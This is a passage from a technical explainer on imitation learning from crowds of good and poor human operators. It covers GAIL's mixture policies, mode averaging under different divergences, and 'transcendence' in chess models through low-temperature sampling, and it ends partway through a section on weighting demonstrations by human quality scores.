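Now suppose the human dataset contains crossings by good and poor operators, and the discriminator has no information about who made which. A good share of α means that

ρ_human(s,a) = α ρ_good(s,a) + (1 − α) ρ_poor(s,a).

It isn't obvious that one policy can match this pool, since the operators differ and each may act on memories or plans that the recorded state leaves out. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that one can. If each trajectory comes from a policy drawn at random from a set, a single policy that looks only at the current state can reproduce the occupancy measure of the whole set. Ho and Ermon use an older result to recover that policy from its occupancy measure:

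π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/ρ(s), where ρ(s) = Σ_a ρ(s,a).

Each group's occupancy measure is the product of how often it visits a state and what it does there, so ρ_good(s,a) = ρ_good(s) π_good(a|s), and likewise for the poor group. Substituting these gives the mixture policy:

π(a|s) = w(s) π_good(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) π_poor(a|s),

w(s) = α ρ_good(s) / [α ρ_good(s) + (1 − α) ρ_poor(s)].

The policy weights each group by its share of the data at each state. For example, suppose α, the good operators' share of all the data, is 0.6, and the state density at the kerb is 0.2 for good operators and 0.5 for poor ones, who hesitate there. The good group contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the poor group contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The policy therefore follows the poor group 62.5% of the time at the kerb, although good operators supply most of the data overall. If good operators stop there with probability 0.9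 and poor ones with probability 0.2, the robot stops with probability 0.46. Weighting the groups 60/40 would have given 0.62.

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, give a similar formula, but its weights use state–action densities instead of state densities. That can't be right in general, because in the kerb example the probabilities of stopping and going would add up to 1.46. They still correctly conclude that matching the pooled data doesn't recover the good policy unless α is 1. To avoid this problem, they train the discriminator with a symmetric loss.

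The formula extends to any number of people. If person i supplies a share ν_i of the data, that person's weight in state s is ν_i ρ_i(s) divided by the sum of ν_j ρ_j(s) over all people j. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) describes the pool as a weighted sum over one optimal policy and n others, and notes that GAIL copies non-optimal behaviour if the demonstrations contain it.

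Poor operators have the most influence in the states that good operators avoid. If only clumsy drivers get stuck against the rim of the fountain, all the recordings of how to get free are theirs, so a robot that gets stuck there will copy them completely, even if α is 0.99.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, behaviour cloning with log loss learns the same policy, because ρ(s,a)/ρ(s) is how frequently people took action a in the recordings of state s. The discriminator therefore doesn't filter out people's errors. Its advantage over behaviour cloning is that it gets closer to the mixture policy when data is limited.

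Laroche and colleagues show that a policy's expected total reward depends only on its occupancy measure, provided the reward depends only on states and actions. The expected reward of the robot's mixture policy is therefore the average of the operators' expected rewards, weighted by their shares of the data, and falls between those of the worst and best operators.

### When the policy is too simple for the crowd

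A policy can only converge to the mixture if it can represent it. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that many policies choose continuous actions from a Gaussian, a bell curve around one preferred value. A bell curve over steering angles can't cover both left and right without also covering the fountain in between. The best available policy then depends on which divergence the training minimises.

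Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, analyse this with a one-step problem that closely matches the fountain example. People go left half the time, right half the time and never straight on. The learner can use only three policies: always left, always right, or a blurred policy. In the fountain example, the blurred policy goes left 30% of the time, right 30% and straight into the fountain 40%, though these percentages are invented.

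| Divergence | Always left | Blurred | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(ρ_human‖ρ_π) | infinite | 0.51 | Blurred |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_human) | 0.69 | infinite | Always left |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.16 | Blurred |

Forward KL gives an infinite penalty if the policy leaves out anything that people do, so a policy trained on it covers both routes around the fountain even if that means sometimes driving into it. This is called mode averaging, where a mode is one of the separate peaks in the data. Behaviour cloning minimises a forward KL over actions, so with squared error the policy averages the two routes and steers straight on. Reverse KL gives an infinite penalty if the policy does anything that people never do, so the policy keeps to one route and drops the other.

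GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is finite in both cases, so the policy it prefers depends on the probabilities. If the blurred policy drove into the fountain 80% of the time, its divergence would rise to 0.42, and GAIL would prefer to go left every time. Ke and colleagues likewise found that Jensen–Shannon fell between the other two divergences as they varied the blurred policy. This may explain why reports about GAIL conflict. Ke and colleagues saw GAIL average the modes in their small test problems, while *Triple-GAIL* (2020) describes it as losing modes when demonstrations contain several habits or skill levels.

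A policy that drops a mode can end up copying the crowd's majority choice instead of its average behaviour. In the cycle-lane example, 70 of 100 operators rolled straight out and 30 waited. If the policy must do one or the other every time, reverse KL is 0.36 for always rolling out and 1.20 for always waiting, so minimising it favours rolling out. Dropping the minority's choice removes errors if the minority is mistaken, but here it removes the careful operators' behaviour. Training may also settle on the minority's choice, because the result depends on the starting policy as well as on the mixture, as Ke and colleagues note.

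They argue that reverse KL is the safer choice for many tasks because a policy that keeps to one demonstrated route fails in predictable ways. Their evidence comes mostly from the one-step problem and a three-by-three grid. The demonstrations in their larger tasks came from trained programs with only one mode. Ghasemipour and colleagues also suspected that seeking a single mode helps, but their experiments neither supported nor refuted this, and they called for tests with multi-modal experts.

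A more flexible policy need not average different behaviours or drop some of them. Some methods also give the policy a latent code, an extra input that selects a style.

### Switching between people's styles

A flexible policy can match the frequency of every action in every state and still make crossings that no person would make. Suppose the robot has to pass the fountain and then a statue. Half the operators pass both on the left and half pass both on the right. Between the two, everyone returns to the middle of the path, so the state in front of the statue doesn't show which way the robot went round the fountain.

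The mixture policy goes left with probability 0.5 at each obstacle, without regard to its earlier choice:

| Route | People | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 50% | 25% |
| Left, right | 0% | 25% |
| Right, left | 0% | 25% |
| Right, right | 50% | 25% |

Half of the robot's crossings combine two people's styles. GAIL can't correct this, because its discriminator receives one state–action pair at a time. At each obstacle, the robot goes left half the time, and so do the people as a group, so D* is 0.5 for every action and all the rewards are equal. With five obstacles, one crossing in 16 would keep to the same side throughout.

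A discriminator that received whole crossings could label every mixed route "agent". With equal numbers of human and robot crossings, it would be right 75% of the time, while the single-step discriminator can do no better than chance. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between state–action distributions is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions. In this example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for state–action pairs and 0.22 for trajectories.

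The timing of actions can go wrong in the same way. Laroche and colleagues describe a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. A memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure stops after a random number of repeats. Suppose that, at the kerb, 70 operators go at once and 30 wait for nine steps before going, and that the recorded state doesn't include the time waited. Leaving discounting aside, the data has 370 steps at the kerb, and operators set off in 100 of them. The mixture policy therefore sets off with probability 100/370, or 27%, at each step. Its average wait of 2.7 steps equals the operators', but it goes at once in only 27% of crossings, compared with 70% for operators, and waits nine steps or more in about 6%, compared with 30%. Most of its waits last between one and eight steps, although no operator waited for any of those lengths of time.

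This makes the policy a poor artificial operator for a simulator, which should reproduce how people behave over a whole crossing. For the delivery robot, switching may do no harm. If the reward depends only on states and actions, and the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next, the expected reward is still the crowd's average. This no longer holds when the state omits something relevant. For example, pedestrians who saw the robot pass the fountain on the left may expect it to pass the statue on the left too. If the state doesn't record what they expect, the robot can't learn that a switch will surprise them.

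Experiments on robot arms suggest that consistency matters less than expected. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, which suggests that the demonstrators weren't reacting only to the current state. Yet policies that chose one action at a time from an out-of-date observation succeeded at least as often as policies that committed to a sequence of actions. The researchers report that their conclusions also held on real robots. However, they used behaviour cloning, and their policies showed little multi-modality. There were probably few distinct styles to switch between, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a crowd whose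 members take clearly different routes.

*IMLE Policy* (2025) treats switching as a problem for any model that captures several modes accurately, and corrects it while the robot is running. The policy proposes a batch of short action sequences, and the robot carries out the one closest to the unfinished part of its previous plan. Every so often it picks a sequence at random so that it can change course. In the square, this would help the robot finish passing the fountain on one side, but it wouldn't make the robot choose the same side at the statue unless the plan reached that far.

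Another option is to train the discriminator on longer stretches of behaviour. The policy would then need a memory, because without one it can't make its choice at the statue depend on what it did at the fountain. Training would also need much more data. Ke and colleagues compare state–action pairs rather than trajectories because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

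### Limited data and unstable training

With unlimited recordings and a perfect discriminator in every round, training would produce the mixture policy. A finite dataset omits most state–action pairs. Ho and Ermon point out that matching it exactly would prevent the robot from ever entering those states or taking those actions, just because nobody recorded them. GAIL relies on neural networks to generalise from recorded pairs to similar ones. But a discriminator that is too flexible can memorise the recordings and reject everything else, including good driving. Chirra and colleagues counter this with a gradient penalty, which discourages D from changing sharply between similar inputs.

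Crowd demonstrations are scarcest in states that few people visit. If only three of a hundred operators got the robot stuck against a fountain, its learned behaviour there would depend on the habits of those three.

Training may also stop before it reaches the best match to the data. On simulated locomotion tasks, Ke and colleagues found that both GAIL and their reverse-KL method got stuck at saddle points, where neither the policy nor the discriminator improves. They got reliable results by mixing in 20% of the true reward, which engineers who need imitation learning usually don't have. In their small test problems, estimates from samples tended to understate the Jensen–Shannon and forward KL divergences, so a policy could seem to match people's behaviour more closely than it did.

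*Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) attributes part of the instability to training three networks at once: the policy, the discriminator and a critic that predicts future reward. Small policy updates keep the networks from disrupting each other but require more rollouts, and the usual algorithms discard each batch of rollouts after one update. Ho and Ermon's method needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the original experts from the true reward.

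The sign of the reward can give the policy habits that aren't in anyone's data. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so when D is close to 0.5 everywhere, each extra step earns about 0.69 and a slow crossing earns more than a quick one. The alternative reward, log D, is always negative, which favours ending the attempt early, even by crashing. Chirra and colleagues think this is why AIRL and GAIL-heuristic, whose rewards were mostly negative, did badly on small arcade games where an episode can end early.

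They also blame GAIL's noisy training on the rewards it gives for poor behaviour. When the agent does something about seven times as often as the expert (ℓ = −2), GAIL still gives it 18% of the reward for a perfect match. They had a language model propose 200 reward functions, and the best one gives less than 1% in the same situation. On the game used for the search, this function brought the agent 20% closer to the expert than GAIL did and raised its score by 12.5%. With no constraint on the discriminator, however, GAIL did slightly better across three games. The new function also doesn't correspond to a known divergence, so there is no proof that it leads to the mixture policy.

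An agent can perform poorly even when the discriminator is close to chance. If the agent matched people exactly, the best discriminator would have a log loss of 0.693 and an accuracy of 50%. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game in which players use pegs to hit a ball, GAIL's discriminator had a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, but the agent played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is a useful cue. The researchers warn that it may also have been telling experts from the agent by the size of their movements alone.

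Human drivers could leave the same kind of clue. If every driver's hand trembles slightly on the joystick and the robot steers smoothly, the tremor may be the easiest way for the discriminator to tell them apart. The robot would then earn a reward for trembling, and might learn to tremble before it learned to stop for bicycles.

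## When the copy outperforms the people it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1450. They use "transcendence" to mean outperforming everyone who produced the training data. A copy of a crowd should never beat the crowd's best member, because with unlimited data, behaviour cloning and GAIL both lead to the mixture policy, whose expected reward is an average of the operators' rewards. The paper attributes the extra skill to how the model picks its moves after training.

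### Why an exact copy cannot win

The theory has k experts. Each input x, such as a chess position, gets an answer y from one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. If f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y, the data follow the average

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x).

Cross-entropy is the log loss of behaviour cloning. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising it produces exactly f̄. The average reward R is linear in the probabilities, so

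R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

This is Proposition 1. For example, if three operators correctly stop at the cycle lane 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the robot stops correctly 70% of the time, which is still less often than the first operator.

The proposition requires every expert to be equally likely to answer every input. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop that requirement. Suppose Ana labels 90% of pedestrian frames correctly but only 50% of bicycle frames, and Ben does the reverse, so each scores 70% on an even mix. If Ana supplies 80% of the pedestrian labels and Ben 80% of the bicycle labels, an exact copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. For two experts a and b, a copy can beat both only if

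E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0,

where r_i(x) is expert i's expected reward on input x and g_i(x) is the probability that an example of x comes from expert i. In other words, the experts must tend to contribute more where they are better.

Recordings of whole crossings don't offer this advantage if all the operators start from the same place, because the mixture policy then earns the average of their rewards. The advantage can appear if Ana starts only near the school and Ben only near the cycle lane.

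### Lowering the temperature

A model gives each action a probability, and a program then draws one. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the probabilities before the draw:

π_τ(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b|s)^(1/τ).

This is the same as dividing the log-probabilities by τ and rescaling.

| Temperature | A 60/40 split becomes | A 51/49 split becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 51/49 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 52/48 |
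| 0.1 | 98/2 | 60/40 |
| 0.001 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, which would turn a 60/40 split into 55/45 even at a temperature τ of 1. With either version, the policy approaches always choosing the most probable action as τ falls to zero, and the proofs rely only on that limit.

Low-temperature sampling, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a majority vote, selects the action with the highest average probability, so consistent people count for more than people who waver. The selected action doesn't need a majority. Suppose a child runs out in front of the robot. Ana swerves left 60% of the time and brakes 40% of the time, while Ben swerves right 60% of the time and brakes 40% of the time. The average probability is 40% for braking and 30% for each swerve. At low temperature the robot always brakes, although Ana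 and Ben both usually swerve.

### When the most popular choice beats every expert

Low-temperature sampling achieves transcendence exactly when always giving the most probable answer would beat the best expert (Proposition 2). The next two propositions describe cases where it does.

Proposition 3 covers a single expert who makes random slips. With probability ρ the expert picks a command at random, and otherwise gives the best one. With five possible commands and ρ = 0.9, the expert gives the best command with probability 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.18. A copy that always chooses the expert's most probable command is right every time, so it can outperform its source even when it learns from one expert rather than a crowd.

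In Proposition 4, the experts have complementary skills. Each is perfect in one area and chooses at random elsewhere. With ten operators and five commands, the average probability is again 0.28 for the right command and 0.18 for each wrong one. The right command has the highest average even with only one skilled operator in the area, because the other nine spread their choices evenly over the commands. The low-temperature copy is therefore right in every area, and it beats each of the ten operators as long as the test covers at least two areas.

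With k operators, the right command's lead over any one wrong command is only 1/k, which matters when data is limited. With ten operators, it takes about 180 recordings of the same state before the lead is twice its standard error. With 100 operators, it takes about 16,000.

### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with 50 million parameters each. The data came from about a billion chess games played on the website Lichess from January to October 2023. The three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. They learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

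The researchers rated the models by their results against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They first rated three of its levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142, using several hundred games against Maia, a family of bots that imitate human players. Each model then played 100 games against each level and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached roughly 1500. They surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts, and the model with the 1500 cap did not surpass its data. The gain for the model with the 1000 cap is large, since under the usual rating formula a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000.

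The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the opponents were engines. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of chess models that don't look ahead, cites a model whose rating differs by about 600 points between human and engine opponents. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable, because the opponents were the same throughout. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had also noticed the effect. They report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of its training data, and they compare the weakest one to "a committee of 1100-rated players".

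To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 100 games that the weakest model played at a temperature of 0.001. At each position, they compared its move with 100 moves drawn at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, with relatively large gains in a small number of positions. It also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move, from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

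The comparison with voting is only approximate because the model chooses one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players choose the pawn move "e4" and 20% choose each of three knight moves, which all begin with "N". At low temperature the model writes "N" first, since 60% of the moves begin that way, and then completes a move only half as popular as e4.

### Why copies of stronger players fall short

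Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data were less varied. They sampled a million games from each dataset and took the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. For each position they calculated the normalised entropy,

−Σ_a p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂ n,

where p(a) is the share of players who chose move a and n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all moves are equally common. The average fell as the rating cap rose. In their interpretation, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

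This evidence is weak because it rests on three datasets. Entropy is also the same whether 60% of players find the right move or 60% make the same mistake, and only the first case helps the copy. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure leaves out much of the middle of the game.

Planning is another possible explanation. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maias, at low temperature, beat the players they imitate, while the strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, falls short of its own except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. If strong players gain their advantage by calculating several moves ahead, a model that doesn't calculate can't recover that advantage by averaging out their errors.

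*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly with a model called Allie. When Allie was set to imitate a 2500-rated player and always played its most probable move, it performed at 2260 against opponents rated 2500. A version that also looked ahead, judging positions by what it had learned from the same human games, performed at 2528. So the human games contained enough information for that level of play, but always choosing the most probable move didn't make full use of it.

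Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, found something similar with individual players. He trained a model on the games of a large pool of strong players, then made 14 versions by training it further on the games of one top player each, including Fischer and Kasparov. All 14 stayed within 40 rating points of the pooled model. The version trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games became better at predicting his moves but lost 40 points. Training on stronger players may still help. An earlier model from the same project, trained on the games of players rated 1800 or more, won 163 of 200 games against the 1500-capped model and lost seven. However, the earlier model is also four times as large.

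### Shared mistakes and outnumbered experts

Low temperature removes errors only when they are scattered across many different wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of a set of fictional facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer, and close to 20% at a temperature of 1. The false answers varied so much that the true answer could be the most common even when few experts knew it.

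People's mistakes are less varied. Anderson and colleagues report that even when a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than 25% of the time. In those positions, the blunder is Maia's most probable move, so lowering the temperature would make the model play it every time.

Unskilled operators can outvote a lone expert with very little agreement on a wrong command. In the example of one skilled operator and nine unskilled ones, the right command loses its lead if the nine favour any single wrong command over it by more than 1/9, or 11 percentage points. With one skilled operator among 100, the threshold is one point.

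At the cycle lane, where only 30% of operators are careful, a lower temperature makes the robot more dangerous. The share of crossings in which a cyclist brakes rises from 7.3% to 8.6% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 10% near zero.

Abreu and colleagues propose that experts who mostly discuss what they know can overcome shared misconceptions. Their models were nearly perfectly accurate with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. However, the procedure they describe gives each expert substituted false facts rather than a misconception the group shares, so it doesn't test the proposal directly. In another experiment, the model had to combine facts from two experts to answer questions that neither could answer alone. It got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Voting can't explain this improvement, because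 the data contained no answers to these questions.

Sharpening the probabilities during training has the same weakness as doing it afterwards. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) adds a penalty on the model's entropy to the cross-entropy loss. The paper covers tasks, such as writing code, that have several correct answers but only one in the training data. Suppose answers 1 and 2 are correct and answer 3 is wrong. A model with probabilities (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) fits a recorded answer 1 better than one with (1/2, 1/2, 0), although it is wrong a quarter of the time. The second model has lower entropy, so a large enough penalty favours it. The penalty improved accuracy on mathematics and coding tests, but the theory assumes that every demonstration is correct. If a crowd splits 60/40, the penalty moves the model towards the majority's answer, whether or not it is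 right.

### States that few people reached

The theory also assumes that the training data include every input the model will face, and that the inputs don't depend on the model's answers. Neither assumption is true of a robot. In a state that only three operators reached, the most popular action may be the habit of two people.

A model that answers well on a fixed set of inputs can therefore still perform badly over a whole task. In one experiment in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, researchers trained a chess model further on puzzle solutions. It got better at solving new puzzles but much worse at playing whole games. The paper attributes the decline to the difference between the puzzle positions and those the model reached in its own games.

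### From likelihood to a discriminator

Zhang and colleagues' theory applies to models trained by likelihood. It carries over to adversarial imitation only if the policy's most probable action in each state is the most common one in the pooled data. That holds if training reaches the mixture policy, but if training falls short, lowering the temperature can make the policy worse. The blurred policy from the fountain example goes straight on more often than it goes left or right, so at low temperature it drives into the fountain every time. If the policy is a bell curve over steering angles, lowering the temperature narrows the curve without moving its centre. If training has already dropped one of the two routes, which Ghasemipour and colleagues would expect more often from GAIL than from behaviour cloning, changing the temperature cannot restore it.

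Even the exact mixture policy may give the most weight to the wrong people. In the earlier kerb example, the hesitant poor operators supplied most of the data and the mixture policy stopped with a probability of 0.46, so at low temperature the robot never stops. Weighting the groups by their overall shares of the data gave a probability of 0.62, which would make the robot always stop at low temperature.

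The engineers would also have to wait until after training to lower the temperature. If they did it earlier, the discriminator's rewards would push the robot back towards the crowd's frequencies, as in the fountain example.

Engineers often do something similar by removing the policy's randomness when they test it. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks and found that removing the randomness improved performance. Each set of demonstrations came from a trained program or a human operator, not a crowd. The improvement may come from removing randomness that the policy needed only for exploration during training, and it isn't evidence that the agents corrected anyone's mistakes by majority vote.

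## Weighting demonstrations by human quality scores

Lowering the temperature makes the robot follow the crowd's most common action, which is wrong at the cycle lane. To do better, the engineers need to know which recordings are good, and they may not need experts to judge them. Wu and colleagues argue that judging a skill is easier than performing it. NBA teams lose the ball 14.3 times per game, so even professional play is an imperfect demonstration, but a fan without a player's reflexes can still recognise the mistakes. Similarly, someone who is clumsy with a joystick may see that the robot should have waited for a bicycle. The engineers could record ordinary crossings, ask people to score some of them, and give the better ones more weight in training.

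### From scores to weights

Let x be a state–action pair, and let the quality score r(x) be the probability that a recording of x comes from good behaviour. If α is again the good share of the pool, the fraction of recordings of x that are good is α ρ_good(x)/ρ_human(x). Setting this equal to r(x) and rearranging gives

ρ_good(x) = r(x) ρ_human(x)/α.

Weighting every recording by r/α therefore turns the pool into a sample of good behaviour. The average score over the pool equals α, so the engineers can estimate α from the scores.

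In the earlier kerb example, the mixture policy stopped only 46% of the time. The weights correct this:

| Action at the kerb | Density in the pool | Score r | Density × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.148 | 0.73 | 0.108 |
| Go | 0.172 | 0.07 | 0.012 |

The last column has a ratio of 90 to 10, which is how often the good operators stop and go.

Stopping is right, but its score is only 0.73 because poor operators sometimes stop too. An annotator who marked each action right or wrong would give stopping a 1 and going a 0, and the robot would learn to stop every time. That might suit a delivery robot, but it wouldn't match the behavior of the good operators, who go 10% of the time.

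### Two ways to use a few scores

Scoring every recording would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues propose two methods that need scores for only some of them. The first is 2IWIL, short for two-step importance weighting imitation learning:

1. Average the available scores to estimate α.
2. Train a classifier to predict r from x.
3. Use the classifier to score the remaining recordings.
4. Run GAIL with a weight of r/α on each human recording.

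The classifier learns from unscored recordings as well. Each scored recording counts as a good example with weight r and as a poor one with weight 1 − r, so its loss is

r ℓ_good(x) + (1 − r) ℓ_poor(x) = r[ℓ_good(x) − ℓ_poor(x)] + ℓ_poor(x),

where ℓ_good and ℓ_poor are the classifier's losses if x is good or poor. The last term doesn't contain a score, so the program can average it over all the recordings. The loss function must reward accurate probabilities, as the logistic loss does. A loss that only rewards putting x on the correct side of a boundary wouldn't produce usable scores.

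Step 4 solves

min_π max_D E_human[(r(x)/α) log D(x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x))].

This is GAIL's objective without the entropy term, except that the policy has to match ρ_good instead of the whole pool. At the cycle lane, 70% of operators rolled out and 30% waited. If waiting scores 1 and rolling out scores 0, α is 0.3, each recording of waiting gets a weight of 3.3, and the robot learns to wait.

The second method, IC-GAIL, doesn't predict any scores. It keeps the human pool as it is and adds poor human behaviour to the agent's side of the comparison, so that the discriminator compares

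α ρ_good + (1 − α) ρ_poor with α ρ_π + (1 − α) ρ_poor.

These are equal only if ρ_π = ρ_good. The poor behaviour comes from the scored recordings, weighted by 1 − r, because (1 − α) ρ_poor(x) = (1 − r(x)) ρ_human(x). The objective becomes

min_π max_D E_human[log D(x)] + α E_π[log(1 − D(x))] + E_scored[(1 − r(x)) log(1 − D(x))].

2IWIL can make errors twice, first when it predicts the scores and again when it matches the weighted data. IC-GAIL avoids the prediction errors, but it learns slowly when good behaviour is rare, because the agent then makes up only a small part of its side of the comparison. For example, suppose good operators wait 90% of the time, poor ones wait 20% of the time, and the robot currently waits half the time. With the best possible discriminator, the rewards are:

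| Good share α | 2IWIL: wait | 2IWIL: go | IC-GAIL: wait | IC-GAIL: go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

At α = 0.1, IC-GAIL hardly rewards waiting more than going. Wu and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent a larger share, λ, whenever α is small. They acknowledge that this biases the objective, and the size of the bias follows from equating the two mixtures:

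ρ_π = [α ρ_good + (λ − α) ρ_poor]/λ.

In the experiments, α was about 1/3 and λ was 0.7, so a policy that matched perfectly would contain only 48% good behaviour. That is better than the 33% in the raw data, but far from the stated goal.

### Experiments with simulated scores

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated locomotion tasks. One fully trained program and two unfinished versions of it each supplied a third of the demonstrations. A classifier trained on the demonstrations, rather than human annotators, scored a random 20% of them. The number of scored examples ranged from four for a hopping robot to 500 for a running one.

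Both methods clearly outperformed ordinary GAIL trained on all the data. They also outperformed weighted GAIL trained only on the scored 20%, so the unscored recordings were useful, and adding more of them improved the results further. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but generally performed better in the end, so 2IWIL may be preferable when practice runs are limited. The improvement was smallest on one of the walking tasks, where weighted GAIL trained on the scored data alone reached only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the fully trained program). The researchers suspect that the scores contained too little information.

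IC-GAIL came close to the fully trained program in four of the five tasks, which is surprising given its biased target. The policy probably didn't match that target exactly, and may have learned the good behaviour instead of the whole mixture. If so, the results are better evidence that the method works on these tasks than that the formula is correct.

To imitate human error, the researchers also added Gaussian noise to the scores on a task with a four-legged robot. Both methods still performed well. But this noise was as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and people may err more often in one direction.

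### What happens when a crowd gives the scores

Wu and colleagues' theory assumes an oracle that gives exact scores. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, replaces the oracle with a crowd. Suppose the score for x is

r̂(x) = r(x) + b(x) + ε,

where b(x) is an error that the crowd tends to make on x, and ε is random noise that averages zero for every x.

For any given discriminator, 2IWIL's weighted sum is linear in the scores, and so is the loss that trains its classifier. The noise therefore averages out. It makes training less stable when there are few scores, but it doesn't change what the policy converges to with unlimited data. The bias does change it. If b̄ is the average bias over the pool, the new target is

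ρ_target(x) = [r(x) + b(x)] ρ_human(x)/(α + b̄).

IC-GAIL has the same target if λ = α, because its objective is also linear in the scores.

For example, if two behaviours are equally common and their true scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the robot should imitate them in a ratio of 9 to 1.

| Crowd's average scores | Kind of error | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | None, or only random noise | 90/10 |
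| 0.45 and 0.05 | All scores halved | 90/10 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | All scores 0.1 too high | 83/17 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | Scores compressed towards the middle | 64/36 |

Halving every score does no harm because it also halves the estimate of α. Compressing the scores more than triples the share of the poor behaviour, and asking a thousand more people who compress their scores in the same way would only produce the 64/36 ratio more reliably. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability from agreement wouldn't detect the problem, since everyone agrees. The engineers would need some recordings of known quality to discover that an average score of 0.7 corresponds to a true quality of 0.9.

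Random errors can also turn into bias at the ends of the scale. Suppose annotators are equally likely to score 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, but can't give scores above 1 or below 0. A true 0.9 then becomes 1.0 or 0.7 and averages 0.85, while a true 0.1 averages 0.15, so the ratio between the two scores changes from 90/10 to 85/15.

A biased target may even be impossible to reach. If annotators score the far side of the cycle lane highly and the kerb poorly, the weighted data may have the robot spending more time on the far side than any policy could achieve, since it has to pass the kerb first. Training then produces the closest match it can find.

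A demonstration's weight also depends on who scores it. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2021) notes that a careful person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimist would. Suppose two operators both deserve 0.6, but a strict annotator gives one 0.4 and a lenient annotator gives the other 0.8. The second operator then gets twice the influence of the first. With enough annotators, assigning recordings to them at random would keep these differences from favouring particular operators.

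Zhang, Cao and colleagues' method, CAIL, needs someone to rank a few demonstrations rather than score them. A strict and a lenient annotator might well produce the same ranking. CAIL starts with a weight for every recorded state–action pair and trains a policy and a reward function on the weighted data. It then adjusts the weights to reduce any errors in how the reward function orders the ranked demonstrations. Because CAIL seeks the weights that lead to the highest reward, they needn't equal r, and the policy it learns may differ from the good operators' average behaviour.

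### When annotators can tell only clear differences

Ranking two demonstrations is difficult when they are about equally good. *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2023) therefore assumes that annotators can compare two demonstrations only if one comes from an expert and the other doesn't. The method draws pairs at random from the pool. In a mixed pair, the annotator always puts the expert's demonstration on a "better" pile and the other on a "worse" pile. If both demonstrations come from experts, or neither does, the annotator puts one on each pile at random.

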